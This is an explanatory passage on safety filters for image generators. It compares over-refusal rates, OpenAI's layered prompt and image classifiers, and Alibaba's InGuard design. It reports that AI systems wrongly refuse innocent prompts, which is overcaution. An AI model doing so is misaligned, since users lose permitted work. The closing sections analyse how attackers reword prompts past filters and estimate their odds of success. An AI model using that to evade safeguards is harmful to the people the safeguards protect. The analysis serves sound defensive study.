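Counting only blocked attacks favours whichever filter refuses the most. To measure how often systems refuse innocent prompts, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025) collected 4,600 that sound dangerous in *OVERT*. One is a request for a tutorial on using fireworks to destroy infrastructure in the video game Minecraft. They tested five systems on samples of these prompts and on harmful counterparts. They counted a response to a harmful prompt as safe if the system refused or drew something harmless.

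| System | Innocent prompts refused | Harmful prompts handled safely |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 2.0% | 19.5% |
| DALL·E 3 for developers | 18.5% | 67.4% |
| Google's Imagen 3 | 29.1% | 57.5% |
| FLUX1.1 Pro | 35.9% | 62.2% |
| DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT | 51.7% | 82.5% |

Across systems and types of risk, safer handling of harmful prompts went with more refusals of innocent ones (rank correlation 0.90). But the developer version of DALL·E 3 handled harmful prompts more safely than Imagen 3 and FLUX1.1 Pro while refusing fewer innocent ones. Cheng and colleagues credit its text filter, which uses a language model.

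Ordinary users would see far fewer refusals than these, because Cheng and colleagues kept only prompts that another model tended to refuse. For prompts about illegal activities, two of the systems refused innocent prompts more often than harmful ones. One innocent prompt about heroin smuggling in a video game was refused, while its counterpart about real smugglers was accepted.

Cheng and colleagues also had a language model reword innocent prompts to avoid refusals, a rare test of how much rewording to pass a real filter changes a prompt's meaning. For prompts that sounded illegal, refusals by DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT fell from 74 to 3 percent, but people judged that only 44 percent of the new prompts kept their original meaning. For prompts that sounded sexual, 66 percent kept it. Replacing sensitive words with neutral ones was especially likely to change the meaning. A person who cared about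 the result might have reworded the prompts better.

In its *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card*, OpenAI (2025) tested the image generator it built into ChatGPT that year on thousands of adversarial conversations written by outside testers. With checks on the prompt and the picture, the system avoided unsafe output 95.5 percent of the time and wrongful refusal 94.1 percent of the time. When the chat model could refuse too, the system avoided unsafe output more often, at 97.1 percent, but avoided wrongful refusal less often, at 85.6 percent.

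With the extra layer, wrongful refusals rose by 8.5 points and unsafe output fell by 1.6. If forbidden and permitted requests were equally common, the layer would be worthwhile only if an unsafe picture were more than about five times as bad as a wrongful refusal. Most real requests are permitted, which raises that ratio, but ordinary requests are also less likely than the testers' to be refused, which lowers it.

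Newer systems still wrongly refuse prompts, some more often than others. *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026), a test of stereotypes in generated pictures, got no image from Google's Nano Banana 2 for 21.2 percent of its requests, including 44 percent of those about race. Some of the refused prompts were neutral, such as one about Bangladesh's social environment toward women. OpenAI's GPT Image 2 returned no image for only 0.3 percent, but it refused when *The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0* (2026) asked it for a map for a game about escaping from a mental hospital.

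### What OpenAI used in 2026

OpenAI now relies mainly on models that judge meaning. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (April 2026), classifiers check the request before it reaches the image generator. A second model, which OpenAI has trained to reason about its content policies, then examines all the text and images that go into the generator, and checks the finished picture before the user sees it.

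OpenAI tested these layers by writing prompts designed to produce forbidden images and generating images from them. A grading model judged each image ten times, and OpenAI used the consensus to classify the image as forbidden or allowed. It then counted how many of the forbidden images each layer would have caught. The second column shows results for a thinking mode, in which the system reasons about the request before drawing.

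| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Forbidden images | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Caught by the prompt check | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Caught by the image check | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Caught by either | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Forbidden images missed by both | 27 | 58 |

The checks caught a smaller share of forbidden images in thinking mode, but that mode also produced fewer of them because OpenAI has trained it to turn forbidden requests into safe pictures. In both modes, about 99 percent of all images were harmless or blocked.

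OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026) describes much the same arrangement, except that language models now check the request at the first stage. The system also analyses uploaded images together with the prompt, to detect edits that are harmful only when the two are combined. OpenAI says it has kept improving the reasoning model with new training, based partly on feedback, and now focuses its evaluations on how harm occurs in real use.

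The September tests compared two new models with Images 2.0:

| Outcome | Images 2.0 | 2.5 Flare | 2.5 Sunburst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe picture | 75.2% | 79.4% | 77.0% |
| Unsafe picture blocked | 23.1% | 19.2% | 21.9% |
| Unsafe picture shown | 1.64% | 1.41% | 1.09% |

The differences in the last row are not statistically significant. For Sunburst, the share of unsafe pictures shown ranged from 0 percent for extremism to 2.86 percent for wrongdoing, such as crime.

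In the April card, Images 2.0 would have shown an unsafe picture 0.9 percent of the time, compared with 1.64 percent in September. The two evaluations may have used different prompts or grading, and the difference between their results is as large as the difference between the old and new models. OpenAI limits its September findings to "a fixed adversarial test set". Those findings show how the safeguards handle prompts that OpenAI thought of, not how they hold up after users have spent months looking for gaps.

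Neither card reports how often the system refuses innocent requests. Neither mentions a word list, but OpenAI may still use one. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), for its video generator, says that testers' findings led to further tuning of "prompt filters, blocklists, and classifier thresholds". A list can be an easy way to enforce a ban on particular names, but an operator who revises it after every round of testing doesn't have a fixed filter.

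### How Alibaba's design differs

Alibaba's researchers describe a prompt classifier followed by an image classifier as the conventional design. They object that the prompt classifier must be small to be fast, which limits its accuracy. They also object that the system can respond to a suspicious request only by refusing it, and they want to avoid generating a whole image before checking it.

*InGuard* moves the checks inside the generator. A classifier grades the prompt's vectors as unsafe, risky or benign. The system refuses unsafe prompts and adjusts the vectors of risky ones to try to produce an acceptable picture. Partway through generation, a detector estimates what the finished picture will contain. If that content looks forbidden, the system stops, which saves at least half the generation steps.

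Alibaba tested this on 10,000 prompts, most of them descriptions of real images written by a model. Unlike OpenAI's 2026 cards, the paper also measures harm to innocent requests. Some of the innocent prompts are deliberately close to forbidden ones. For example, the benchmark forbids five cartoon characters, including Doraemon, but permits lookalikes and other characters from the same series. On five open generators, the results were safe 97.9 to 98.8 percent of the time, at least as often as with the conventional design, and the system disturbed 57.5 to 73.5 percent fewer innocent requests than that design did.

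These percentages can't be compared directly with OpenAI's, because each company wrote its own prompts and set its own rules. Alibaba's paper is also research on open models, so it doesn't establish what the company's public services use. Still, the two companies take the same general approach, which doesn't depend on having listed the right word. Both judge the request by its meaning, examine the picture or an estimate of it, and try to turn some forbidden requests into harmless pictures.

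### What remains of the argument against fixed lists

OpenAI's system weakens most of the five premises behind the argument that a fixed list loses: the filter is fixed, the attacker knows the filter, an unlisted equivalent wording exists, using that wording takes little enough effort, and the generator produces the intended image from it.

OpenAI revises its safeguards, but its system cards don't give a schedule, so an attacker may face the same rule for weeks or months. The attacker also has no blocklist to read and sees only refusals, which could come from any of several checks.

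Equivalent wording is harder to find when a language model checks the prompts, because the model can also recognize synonyms. In Liu and colleagues' test, the language model was slightly more accurate on prompts with synonyms than on prompts that named the concept, while the word list lost most of its effectiveness. To get past this kind of check, a prompt has to convey the concept to the generator but not to the checking model. A better generator makes a fixed word list less effective, but it helps the attacker less against a checking model that improves at the same rate.

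Checking the finished picture reduces the value of rewording a prompt more than anything else does. "Hound" gets past the club's word list, but the picture still shows a dog. The attacker has to accept a picture that looks less like what they wanted or hope that the check makes a mistake.

In OpenAI's April figures for standard mode, the prompt check missed 156 of the forbidden images, and the image check would have caught 129 of those. By this rough estimate, an attacker who got past the prompt check would have received the image about 17 percent of the time.

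Suppose the 50 attackers face the list e0–e1, followed by an image check with this success rate, and incur the modification cost on every try. Of the unlisted expressions, e2 has the lowest modification cost, at 2. Even the ten attackers with an evasion gain of 10 would gain only 0.17 × 10 = 1.7 per try on average, so none of the 50 has a reason to reword. Without the image check, the same list let 30 of them through.

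The result depends on the attackers being unable to improve their odds. If rewording a prompt makes the picture worse, that matters to an attacker only when a picture gets through, and the attacker can keep trying. At 17 percent, one success takes about six tries on average, unless the service suspends the account first. But the 17 percent is an average over OpenAI's test prompts, and attackers would improve their odds by looking for the kinds of pictures that the image check regularly misses.

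Image checks also help less when the harm isn't visible. Cheng and colleagues note that a picture that violates someone's privacy or demeans a group may look harmless to anyone who hasn't seen the prompt. OpenAI's reasoning model checks the prompt as well, but if the attacker has removed the name or insult from it and the picture looks ordinary, neither contains much evidence of harm.
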